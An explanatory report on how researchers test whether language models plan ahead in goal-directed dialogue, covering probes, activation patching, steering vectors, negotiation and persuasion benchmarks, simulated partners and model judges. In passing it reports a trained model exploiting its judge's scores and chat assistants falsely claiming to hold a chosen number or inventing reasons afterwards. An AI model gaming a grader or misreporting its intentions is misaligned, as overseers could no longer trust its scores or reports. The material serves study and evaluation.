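# Planning in multi-turn dialogue by language models, and steering their internal states towards a conversational goal

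## Goal-directed conversation, and how a model's internal states are read and changed

Goal-directed dialogue is conversation in which a speaker pursues an outcome that an observer can score afterwards, such as a sale, a donation or a solved problem. Suppose a buyer wants a used bicycle listed at $200. Before naming a figure, the buyer asks why the seller is getting rid of it, and she says she is moving abroad on Saturday. The buyer offers $150 in cash and promises to collect the bicycle on Friday evening, and she accepts. An opening offer of $150 could easily have failed, because the buyer would not have known to promise Friday. Asking the question gained the buyer nothing immediately, but it made the later offer possible.

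A language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can produce this exchange, but the transcript alone doesn't show why it did. The model may have asked the question because buyers in its training text tend to ask such things, or because of what an answer would allow, which is roughly what planning means. Kenneth Li, in The Gradient's *What's Missing From LLM Chatbots* (2024), suspected that chatbots mostly lacked that kind of purpose. Training on human ratings, in its original form, treated each reply as a separate problem, so a question got no credit for helping to reach a deal several turns later. To learn more than the transcript shows, researchers examine the numbers a model computes as it produces text, and try changing them.

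### How a model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it to the sequence. The computation then runs again on the longer sequence, so a reply of 60 tokens takes 60 such steps.

Within each step the model first turns every token into a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds something to each list. Part of the addition comes from attention, a mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens, and part comes from a small network that works on each token's list separately. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state, written *h*. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's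 hidden state with a stored vector *u* for each vocabulary item, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

p(token *i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ · *h*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ · *h*)

In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens cannot change its hidden states.

A language model processes only a string of tokens, so in a conversation, as Li explains, the software around it formats the instructions and all past messages into one string, with markers to separate the speakers. At the next turn, the model processes the same string with the new messages added at the end. Its weights, the numbers fixed in training, don't change between turns. Most systems store some intermediate results from earlier tokens to save time, but these add no information, because running the same text through the same weights gives the same results, apart from rounding.

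A model has no private notepad on which to write a plan such as "offer Friday collection in two turns' time". If an intention formed at turn two still affects the model's reply at turn four, it was carried either by the text of the conversation or by hidden states that the model recomputes from that text. The second route works because the states at the end of the seller's message are the same at turn four as at turn two, and later tokens can draw on them through attention.

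Many recent models write out reasoning before they reply. That reasoning counts as text for as long as the software keeps it in the history, but some systems delete it before the next turn. When a researcher edits a hidden state by hand, the edit can persist in the stored results, but if the system recomputes everything from the text, only the words the model wrote under the edit's influence remain.

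### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state. Suppose a researcher wants to know if a model's hidden states encode whether the seller is in a hurry. The researcher collects several hundred conversations, labels each seller as hurried or not, and records the hidden state *h* at the end of the seller's message in one layer. To fit the probe, the researcher finds weights *w* and a constant *b* such that σ(*w* · *h* + *b*) is near 1 for the hurried sellers and near 0 for the others, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher then tests the probe on conversations that weren't used to fit it.

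A probe's high accuracy shows that a simple formula can extract the information from the model's internal states, but not that the model uses it when composing a reply. The probe may also have detected a correlated feature, such as message length if hurried sellers write short messages. This is a greater concern in studies of planning, where the probe predicts something later in the conversation, because the opening of a conversation reveals a lot about how it will end. A fair comparison needs a second classifier that is given only the text.

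Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects a model's output. The researcher runs the model on two versions of a conversation, one where the seller is moving on Saturday and one where she has only bought a newer bicycle. Suppose that at one point in the reply the model gives the token "Friday" a probability of 0.60 in the first version and 0.10 in the second. The researcher then reruns the second version, but replaces the hidden state at one token and one layer with its counterpart from the first, and lets the remaining layers compute normally. If the probability of "Friday" rises to 0.40, the swap has recovered (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 60%, of the difference. This shows that the state affects the output, but it is less certain which information in the state is responsible, because a whole hidden state holds much besides the seller's hurry. If the swap has no effect,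 the state may still carry the relevant information, because the model may keep the same information at several tokens.

Steering changes what a model writes by intervening on its internal vectors while its weights stay fixed. The simplest version adds a steering vector *v* to the hidden state, with a number α to set the strength:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Researchers often compute *v* as a difference of means, which is the average hidden state over examples that show the wanted behaviour minus the average over examples that lack it.

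Suppose each state has only two numbers. Two replies that ask the seller a question have states (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2). Two replies that go straight to a price have states (1, 2) and (1, 4), which average to (1, 3). The difference between the averages is *v* = (3, −1). If the model's state before a reply in a new conversation is (2, 2), adding α*v* with α = 0.5 gives (3.5, 1.5), which is much closer to the question-asking average. With α = 3, the result is (11, −1), which is far from all four examples, and an edit that large can damage the model's grammar as well as its bargaining style.

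The effect of an edit at the last layer on the words follows from the probability formula. For example, if the stored vector for "why" equals that for "$150" plus (1, 0), the edit with α = 0.5 raises the score of "why" relative to "$150" by 1.5, which multiplies its relative odds by exp(1.5), about 4.5. Real models rescale the state just before computing the scores, which changes the exact figure. After an edit at an earlier layer, later computation can amplify or cancel the effect, so researchers try several layers and strengths and keep what works.

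This procedure does not require the model to have a plan. A vector that makes questions more frequent may improve bargaining because questions help on average, even though it is applied just as strongly in turns where a question is useless. Other methods choose a new intervention each turn. In Dialogue Action Tokens, for example, a small trained planner makes that choice. The planner is added to the model, so its success also doesn't show what the model was doing without it.

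### Where the conversations take place

Much of the work on social goals uses Sotopia, a role-playing environment introduced in *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). It has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, with five pairs of characters per scenario, which gives 450 tasks. Each player sees the scenario, its own profile and its own goal, but not the other player's goal. For example, one player might want to sell a chair for $90 while the other wants to buy it for $80. The players alternate for at most 20 turns, and in each turn a player may speak, gesture, act, stay silent or leave. When a model plays, the software gives it a new prompt each turn containing the scenario, its character and the history so far.

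A judge then scores each player on seven dimensions. The table gives each dimension's range, GPT-4's average score as a player in 2023 (with GPT-4 also as the judge), and the correlation between the scores that GPT-4 and people gave to roles played by models. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| Dimension | Range | GPT-4's average | Correlation, judge and people |
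|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 7.62 | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 1.94 | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 9.28 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge gained | 0 to 10 | 3.73 | 0.33 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | −0.07 | 0.33 |
| Secrets kept | −10 to 0 | −0.14 | 0.22 |

Papers often report an overall score, the plain average of the seven dimensions. Because the ranges differ, dimensions that tend to score high contribute more to that average. Believability alone makes up 40% of GPT-4's total, so the goal score better indicates whether a conversation made progress towards its goal.

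The "hard" subset of Sotopia varies from paper to paper. Zhou and colleagues picked the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a study of training on highly rated conversations, used 14 hard scenarios. *SOTOPIA-Ω* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a subset of 70 tasks, which matches 14 scenarios with five pairs each. Comparing hard scores across papers therefore requires checking which set each paper used.

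On the original 20 tasks, people reached a goal score of 6.15 with each other, while GPT-4 reached 4.85 with people. Some transcripts show GPT-4 failing to look ahead. With a buying target of $454, it sometimes opened at $454, so any concession would take it over its target. A human buyer opened at $400, which left room to concede. Current models are several generations newer, but the example shows the kind of planning failure the test can detect. Fewer turns may matter than the limit of 20 suggests. When Zhang and colleagues scored GPT-4's conversations with itself turn by turn, goal scores barely moved after the first few turns, and deadlocks typically set in after about six turns.

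Two collections of human dialogue supply more specific goals. For CraigslistBargain, He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, paid people to haggle over items from 1,402 real online listings, and gathered 6,682 dialogues averaging 9.2 turns. Both sides see the listing price. The buyer also gets a private target at 50%, 70% or 90% of it. In one dialogue the item is a ten-year-old television listed at $275, with a target of $192. The buyer first asks about its condition, hears that it has a new lamp and no scratches, and then offers $150. They settle at $225 with free delivery. (The early question may or may not have helped; the authors do not credit it with the deal.)

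The scoring rule that He and colleagues used for training gives a buyer 1 at the target price, a seller 1 at the listing price, and both of them 0 at the midpoint, here $233.50. At $225 the buyer scores (233.50 − 225) / (233.50 − 192), about 0.2, and the seller −0.2. Failure to agree scores −1. The score can be calculated without a judge, but it doesn't count the free delivery.

In PersuasionForGood, only one speaker is given a goal. For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired online workers and asked one in each pair to persuade the other to give part of the task payment to the charity Save the Children. Across 1,017 dialogues, 54% of the people being persuaded donated, entering the amount privately afterwards. The researchers labelled the sentences of 300 dialogues with ten persuasion strategies and found a rough order. Persuaders asked whether the other person knew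 the charity mainly in the first three turns, also appealed to its credibility early, and gave practical details of donating late. Finding out whether this order itself raises donations would take an experiment that varied it.

### Simulated partners

Training a dialogue planner takes thousands of conversations, more than most projects can pay people to hold, so a second language model usually plays the other speaker. The best direct comparisons between these simulated speakers and real people come from customer service tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a return.

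Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated customers bring the same 165 tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Simulated customers volunteered information that people held back, and they stayed polite. With GPT-4o as the customer, 49% of turns were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% for people. Prompting GPT-5-mini to act more like the human customers improved some features but made the overall match worse.

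A fixed correction for overly easy simulated partners would not solve this, because simulation underestimates an agent's success on some tasks and overestimates it on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted retail tasks by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated customer. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Changing only the model that played the customer raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference as large as many improvements a new method might report.

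The problem looks worse for persuasion, where the outcome is whether the partner changes their mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from an online forum where people state a view and publicly mark the replies that changed it. Eight models played the original poster and judged 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Agreement with the real posters was measured with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

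The models also agreed with one another much more than with people, so checking a result with a second simulated partner is less reassuring than it seems. The models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas new content persuaded people more. Each judgment concerned a single message without any prior conversation.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied longer exchanges by asking people to report their belief after every message from a model arguing against their view. About half the participants hardly moved. The others shifted a lot early on and then drifted partway back. Ordinary prompted models simulating the participants did not reproduce these patterns, and the choice of simulated partner changed which persuader performed best. A simulated partner built around an explicit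 network of related beliefs did better, scoring 81.3 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people and 64.7 for a plain prompted model. However, a language model gave those scores, so they depend on how well it judges human-likeness.

### Model judges

*A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes scoring by a strong language model as standard practice. For Sotopia, *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on retraining social agents, states that GPT-4o's ratings of goal and relationship "closely align with human evaluations". The correlations from the original Sotopia study, which used the older GPT-4, support this fairly well for goal (0.71) and less well for relationship (0.56, which means that the judge's scores account for about 31% of the variation in people's scores). People did not agree perfectly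 with each other either, and when GPT-4's score differed from their average, it was more often too high.

In emotional support, how well a model judge agrees with people depends on which system it is scoring. *ES-MemEval* (2026) compared a judge's ratings with people's on 30 dialogue examples and found a kappa of 0.57 for one version of a system and 0.19 for another. The second figure is low partly because kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, which was high because people rated nearly all of that version's replies highly. The judge and people gave identical ratings in 86.7% of cases. The judge was seldom far off, but it could hardly rank replies that were all good, and comparing two steering methods requires ranking their replies.

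Model judges can also be biased. In the customer-service study, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness more than a point higher than the people who had dealt with it did, on a scale of at most five options, but rated task success slightly lower. Conversation length can also affect scores. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, a model judge gave simulated users 0.851 and a reference set of dialogues 0.772, partly because the scoring rubric rewarded longer exchanges with more follow-up. Scoring by fixed rules can also disagree with people's judgments. The customer-service benchmark checks the final database against an expected result, and people counted 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successes.

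The most serious problem arises when a model is trained on a judge's scores. *SOTOPIA-π* trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on conversations that GPT-4 had scored highly for goal completion. On the hard scenarios, GPT-4 then gave the trained model 5.71 and a GPT-4 player 5.89, while human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. GPT-4 had therefore overrated the trained model by 1.42 points and the GPT-4 player by only 0.64. Its scores had correlated well with human ratings for untrained models, but they were less reliable for a model that had learned from them. Any planner or steering method tuned on a judge's scores runs the same risk if that judge also scores the final test.

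## What it means to plan several turns ahead

Most goal-directed conversations are scored only at the end, so it is unclear which message was responsible for the score. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards, handles this by treating the conversation as a decision process. The same mathematics describes what a speaker gains by looking ahead.

### Dialogue as a decision process

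*Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the state *s* as the scenario together with the conversation so far, and an action *a* as one message. The next state adds that message and the partner's reply to the history. After each round, a judge or a formula assigns a reward *r*. The paper compares this to chess, except that the consequences of a move are harder to predict. For example, the same question from a buyer can lead to many different states, depending on how the seller answers.

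The return is the total reward from now until the conversation ends. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The value of an action, Q(*s*, *a*), is the return that a speaker can expect after taking it:

Q(*s*, *a*) = *r* + γ E[Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the speaker's next action. E is an average over what might happen in between, mainly the partner's possible replies. Someone who knows the values in the last round can use the equation to work backwards to the first.

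Suppose a buyer has two messages left, and a deal is worth 10 points. An offer made now succeeds 40% of the time. If the seller refuses, a second offer succeeds only 10% of the time. Asking a question first earns nothing, but it raises the next offer's chance to 70%. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

Q(offer now) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 = 4 + 0.54 = 4.54

Q(ask first) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3

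A buyer who maximises immediate reward makes the offer, because it earns 4 points now and asking earns 0. This choice gives up 1.76 points on average. Asking is better whenever γ is above 0.625. Training that rates each reply separately amounts to setting γ to zero.

The 70% most naturally comes from information the buyer gains by asking. Suppose half of all sellers care most about a quick collection and the other half care most about cash. An offer that meets the seller's concern succeeds 70% of the time, and one that doesn't succeeds 10% of the time. A buyer who doesn't know which kind of seller this is succeeds 40% of the time, the average of the two. A truthful answer raises that to 70%. Even if some sellers give an uninformative answer, asking is worthwhile as long as more than about 35% of them give a useful one.

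*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) presents a dialogue system built around this trade-off. The system keeps a list of candidates for what the user wants and a measure of the remaining uncertainty, and updates both after each reply. Before each message, it compares the benefit of learning more with the benefit of committing to a candidate.

### Why a well-timed question proves little

A model can choose the action worth 6.3 without working out that number. Imitating negotiators who usually ask before they offer would be enough.

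Training can also instil the habit deliberately. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) observed that models trained on next-turn rewards tend to answer an unclear request at once instead of asking what the user wants. They instead rewarded each candidate reply according to the expected score of the whole conversation that would follow, which they estimated by having another model play the user for a few turns and scoring the results. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to prefer the replies with higher estimates. On a document-editing task, a model judge's rating of how interactive the assistant was rose from 0.46 to 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the simulation took place only during training. The finished model writes replies in the ordinary way, so it may ask questions out of a habit learned from the simulated conversations, without looking ahead itself.

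A model's behaviour can also hide planning that did take place. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose neural network can choose a move without a separate search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined puzzles in which the winning move appeared in the network's middle layers but the final output favoured a quieter one. The network had looked ahead: its hidden states represented the later moves of the winning line, and those representations affected which move it preferred. In 97.0% of cases, its own estimate of the winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

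There is a limit to this scepticism, because success on a wide enough range of goals does reveal something about the agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that can pursue many goals, each with up to *n* steps in order, and that succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. They proved that its choices alone are enough to estimate the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

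√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the estimate is within about 0.10 of the true value for goals of 50 steps. For goals of two steps, the error bound is 0.72, which is too large to be useful. Richens and colleagues proved that no such estimate is possible for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

The theorem fits conversation poorly because its proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. In a conversation, the agent can't see a seller's thoughts or take back a message. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's overall behaviour contains a predictive model, not that the agent used that model when it asked a particular question.

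### Habits, forecasts, intentions and comparisons

At least four different processes could produce the buyer's question, and they call for different evidence.

If asking the question is a habit, the present situation triggers it directly, so changing what the buyer could do with the answer should make little difference. Wu and colleagues saw something like this when they instructed the untrained model to ask for clarification, and it sometimes asked when it didn't need to.

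A forecast is information in the hidden states about what is likely to come. A model might represent early on that the conversation will turn to collection dates, as such conversations often do, without that affecting what it says now. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes a "planning-compatible representation", from which a probe can read the future word, from a "causally active planning site", where replacing the hidden state redirects the text. When models wrote rhyming couplets, the largest model in each of three families had a planning-compatible representation at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B also had a causally active planning site.

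An intention is a choice made at one turn that governs a later turn. Chat models have trouble with intentions when the choice is arbitrary. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model picks a number and answers honestly, its ten probabilities of saying yes must add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05 because they said no to almost every number. One version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, but more than half of that came from saying yes to 7.

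Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but the problem has persisted. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, played five number-guessing games against ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. Each time, the assistant claimed to have chosen a number but contradicted its own earlier answers.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved why this happens in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose a model hosts a game of Hangman, and the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "car". The player guesses the letter T. A model that sees only the public conversation gives each reply the same probability whichever word it supposedly chose, because the choice is not recorded in the text. It therefore cannot guarantee the right answer for both words. They name negotiation and tutoring among the tasks that this affects.

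The theorem does not rule out intentions that follow from the text. A model that always picks seven can pick it again on every turn. A buyer model can arrive at "offer a quick collection" on every turn if the scenario gives it a van and the seller has mentioned a deadline. Most useful plans in a negotiation are based on details like these. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that an arbitrary choice can also persist if the model writes it into reasoning that the software keeps.

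Asking the model about its intentions afterwards doesn't help much. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which the model "secretly" picks a number and the software removes all randomness until the final question, so every run reaches that question in the same internal state. If the runs still end with different numbers, the model cannot have chosen those numbers earlier. Similarly, if a buyer model offers Friday collection and then says this was why it asked about the move, it may have come up with that reason only afterwards.

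Comparing alternative futures is the most demanding of the four. The model would have to represent what might follow from asking and what might follow from offering, and use those representations to choose between them. Holding the two values, 4.54 and 6.3, is not enough, since the model could have learned them in training without representing the conversations that might follow. Chess again provides the clearest case. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that it considers several lines of play.

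### Two conditions for latent planning

Latent planning is planning that a model carries in its hidden states and does not write out. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for it. The hidden states must contain a representation of a future word or concept, and that representation must do two things:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce the word or concept later, beyond the very next token.
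- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to produce preceding text that makes the word or concept fit.

A model writing "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" meets both conditions if a representation of "accountant" is already active after "is" and leads the model to write "an" instead of "a", and then "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found such mechanisms in Qwen3 models.

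To count as a plan, a representation of future output has to cause that output. Being able to read the future output from a hidden state is not enough. For example, a probe could probably read several future numbers from the hidden states of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but the model needs no plan because each number follows from the one before.

The second counterexample is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That satisfies the forward condition. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" probably didn't influence the wording that leads up to "Austin".

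In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turn the same idea into a stricter test. They suppress the suspected plan and require that the next token changes, that at least one token on the way to the goal changes, and that the goal itself disappears. They exclude cases where the goal word already appears in the prompt, because the model may just be attending to it, and cases where the suppression produces nonsense.

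In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) test whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme. They take the second line of a model's couplet, remove its last word, hide the first line, and have the model complete the second line. If the model produces the original rhyme more often than chance, the remaining words did prepare for it.

Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why pretraining may do little to encourage planning. The model predicts each token of a human text and then receives the correct one, whatever it predicted. Even if it fails to predict the buyer's useful question, the question and the seller's answer still appear in its context. In reinforcement learning on its own conversations, a model that doesn't ask the question has to continue without the answer, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

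### Extending the conditions across a partner's reply

These definitions concern text that one model writes without interruption. Extending them to conversation is this report's proposal, not an established test. Suppose the buyer asks a question at turn *t*, the seller answers at turn *t* + 1, and the buyer makes an offer at turn *t* + 2. For the buyer to be planning, a representation present at turn *t* would have to both cause the offer and shape the question to prepare for it.

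The simplest experiment, suppressing the representation at turn *t* and seeing whether the offer disappears later in the conversation, would not be convincing evidence of planning. The edit might only stop the buyer from asking the question. The seller would then never mention her move, and the buyer would have no reason to offer Friday collection. The offer would disappear because the edit changed what was said, even if the model had never planned beyond its question.

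A better experiment separates the two conditions. The scenario gives the buyer a van and a free week, so that quick collection is a useful offer, but doesn't mention collection. Researchers look for a representation of that offer at the end of the seller's greeting, before the buyer has written anything. They then suppress it and measure how often the buyer still asks why the seller is selling. If the buyer asks less often, the representation may have been shaping the current turn.

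The edit could also have this effect by making the whole subject of moving house less likely to come up. Repeating the edit in a scenario where the buyer lives abroad and cannot collect anything would help to distinguish this kind of association from planning. The effect should mostly vanish there if it comes from planning, but persist if it comes from association.

To test the forward condition, the experimenter would use the same question and the same scripted answer in both the edited and the unedited run, and would keep the edited states in memory instead of recomputing them from the text. Any difference in the offer at turn *t* + 2 would then have to come through the hidden states.

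The most likely result may be a positive backward test and a negative forward one. That would mean the model looked ahead to choose its question, then worked out its offer afresh from the answer. Strictly, this fails the forward condition, but it would still be sensible bargaining, because a buyer shouldn't settle on Friday collection before hearing whether the seller is in a hurry. At turn *t*, a good negotiator has a conditional plan, such as offering quick collection if the seller is leaving soon and cash if she isn't. The experiment would therefore need several scripted answers, with a separate measurement for each.

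Planning is harder to study in conversation than in rhyme. When a model writes a couplet, it writes every word between the plan and its fulfilment, the first line fixes the target sound, and a pronouncing dictionary can be used to check the result. In a conversation, somebody else writes turn *t* + 1 and may rule out the planned move. The move can also be worded in many ways, so human readers or another model are needed to recognise it.

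An unpredictable partner also makes the average effect of an edit smaller. Suppose an edit lowers the chance of a quick-collection offer from 80% to 50% when the seller mentions a deadline, and leaves it at 10% when she doesn't. If only 30% of sellers mention one, the edit lowers the overall rate from 31% to 22%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 370 conversations with the edit and as many without it. If every seller mentioned a deadline, about 36 of each would be enough. Scripting the seller's answers restores the larger effect, but the experiment then can't measure how often the plan matters with real partners.

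The closest precedent comes from chess, where an opponent also replies between a player's moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they ran Leela's network on a slightly altered position and copied the resulting hidden states into its run on the original, one square at a time. Replacing the state of the square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect. At one layer, it reduced the odds of the correct current move by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the state of the most influential unrelated square would lower it to about 37%.

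This resembles the backward condition, since a representation of a later move influences the present one. The forward condition has no counterpart, because the network carries nothing over from one position to the next. The puzzles also favour look-ahead more than conversation does. In 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent took a piece the player had sacrificed. Jenner and colleagues describe the opponent's move as typically obvious, but a seller can answer "Why are you selling it?" in many ways.

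## What hidden states reveal about text not yet written

Researchers must find a hidden state that might contain a plan before they can test whether it does. Most have started by trying to predict a model's later text from its current hidden states. Nearly all of this work studies a single response, so no conversation partner speaks between the hidden state and the predicted text.

### A few tokens ahead

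Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", a language model will probably continue with "New York City". Its hidden state at "in" must contain something that leads to "New", the next token. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same state also contains "York" and "City". They tried to recover up to three tokens beyond the next one from a hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers.

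A linear probe on a middle layer of GPT-J identified the token after next about 25% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a table of common token pairs, which guesses each token from the one before it. Pal and colleagues raised the accuracy to just over 48% by using GPT-J itself to decode the hidden state. They copied the state into a second run of the model, on an unrelated prompt, and had the model continue from there. The prompt consisted of ten artificial tokens, which they trained to draw out as much information as possible from the copied state.

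The test's design makes the 48% less impressive. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. When they read out the token after next, they also supplied the next token, so the second run could predict "York" simply because it tends to follow "New". The table of pairs had that token too, but nothing before it, whereas the hidden state reflected about 500 tokens of context. The gap between 48% and 20% therefore shows that the state carries a lot of context, but not that GPT-J had already settled on "York". Accuracy also rose with the probability GPT-J gave its next token, from 26% where that probability was below 0.3 to 95% where it was above 0.9.

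On general text, probes quickly lose accuracy as they predict further ahead. Ma and Rui found in three models that by eight tokens ahead, probes do no better than guessing from word frequencies.

### Preparation or by-product

It is not obvious why a model trained to predict the next token should have any information about later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations:

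- **Pre-caching:** the model computes something now that only later tokens need.
- **Breadcrumbs:** the model computes what it needs for the next token, and the result happens to help with later tokens too.

Suppose a model reads that the seller of a bicycle is moving abroad on Saturday. It may encode her deadline because that helps to predict the next few words, "so it has to go", and then use the same information 30 tokens later to offer collection on Friday. In that case, the information is a breadcrumb. The model is pre-caching if it instead works out a collection day while still reading her message, when the next word doesn't depend on one.

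Pre-caching is possible because training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of prediction error across all the tokens in a passage. Later tokens draw on earlier hidden states through attention, so an error at token 50 can change how the model computes its states at token 10. Wu and colleagues blocked this influence with what they called myopic training, which trains the computation at each token only to predict the next one. Later tokens could still attend to the earlier states, but those states were not trained to be useful to them. The extra loss of a myopic model, which they called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

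The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. A two-layer model reads random numbers and at each position must output either the current number *x* or the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small model, but it can easily compute one at each position and store it. Ordinary training produced this solution. When the task required the sum 30% of the time, the normalised error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic training and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. The ordinarily trained model still stored the sines when the task required the sum only 1% of the time, although about 90% of them then went unused.

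The result was different for English text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier tokens. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, so breadcrumbs account for nearly all of that benefit. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in the Pythia family, which they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. Today's models are far larger and may prepare more. The passages were also shorter than many single messages in a negotiation, so the experiment could not detect preparation over longer spans.

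*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for ordinary training. But pre-caching need not involve any decision about what to write. For instance, a model may record at each token which token came before it, because later layers can use these records to find and continue repeated phrases.

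Rofin and colleagues also tested whether look-ahead probes detect information prepared for later tokens. They used features of Gemma 2 2B, which are directions in its hidden states that each tend to represent one recognisable property. They removed each feature at one token and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further on, and checked which features the maps relied on. Features that mainly served later tokens contributed less than features that mainly served the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, which is fair for general text over a few tokens. The result has less bearing on special cases such as rhyme, where preparation would help more.

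### Properties of a whole answer

A model could have a rough idea of its answer without holding any particular future token. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for such ideas in the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with the base versions that had not been trained to chat. Their probes were small neural networks that predicted six properties of the coming answer:

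- its length in tokens
- the number of reasoning steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which of four animals the model would introduce into a story
- which of five options it would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly.

For the chat models, predicted length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values. The other four predictions beat chance, which is 25% for the animals, 20% for the five options and 50% for the last two properties. Probes trained on one set of prompts also worked on another set for the same task, though less accurately, so they hadn't just learned quirks of one dataset. Within each model family, larger models gave better results.

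Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better, still far worse than the probes. Dong and colleagues conclude that models hold more of a plan than they can report.

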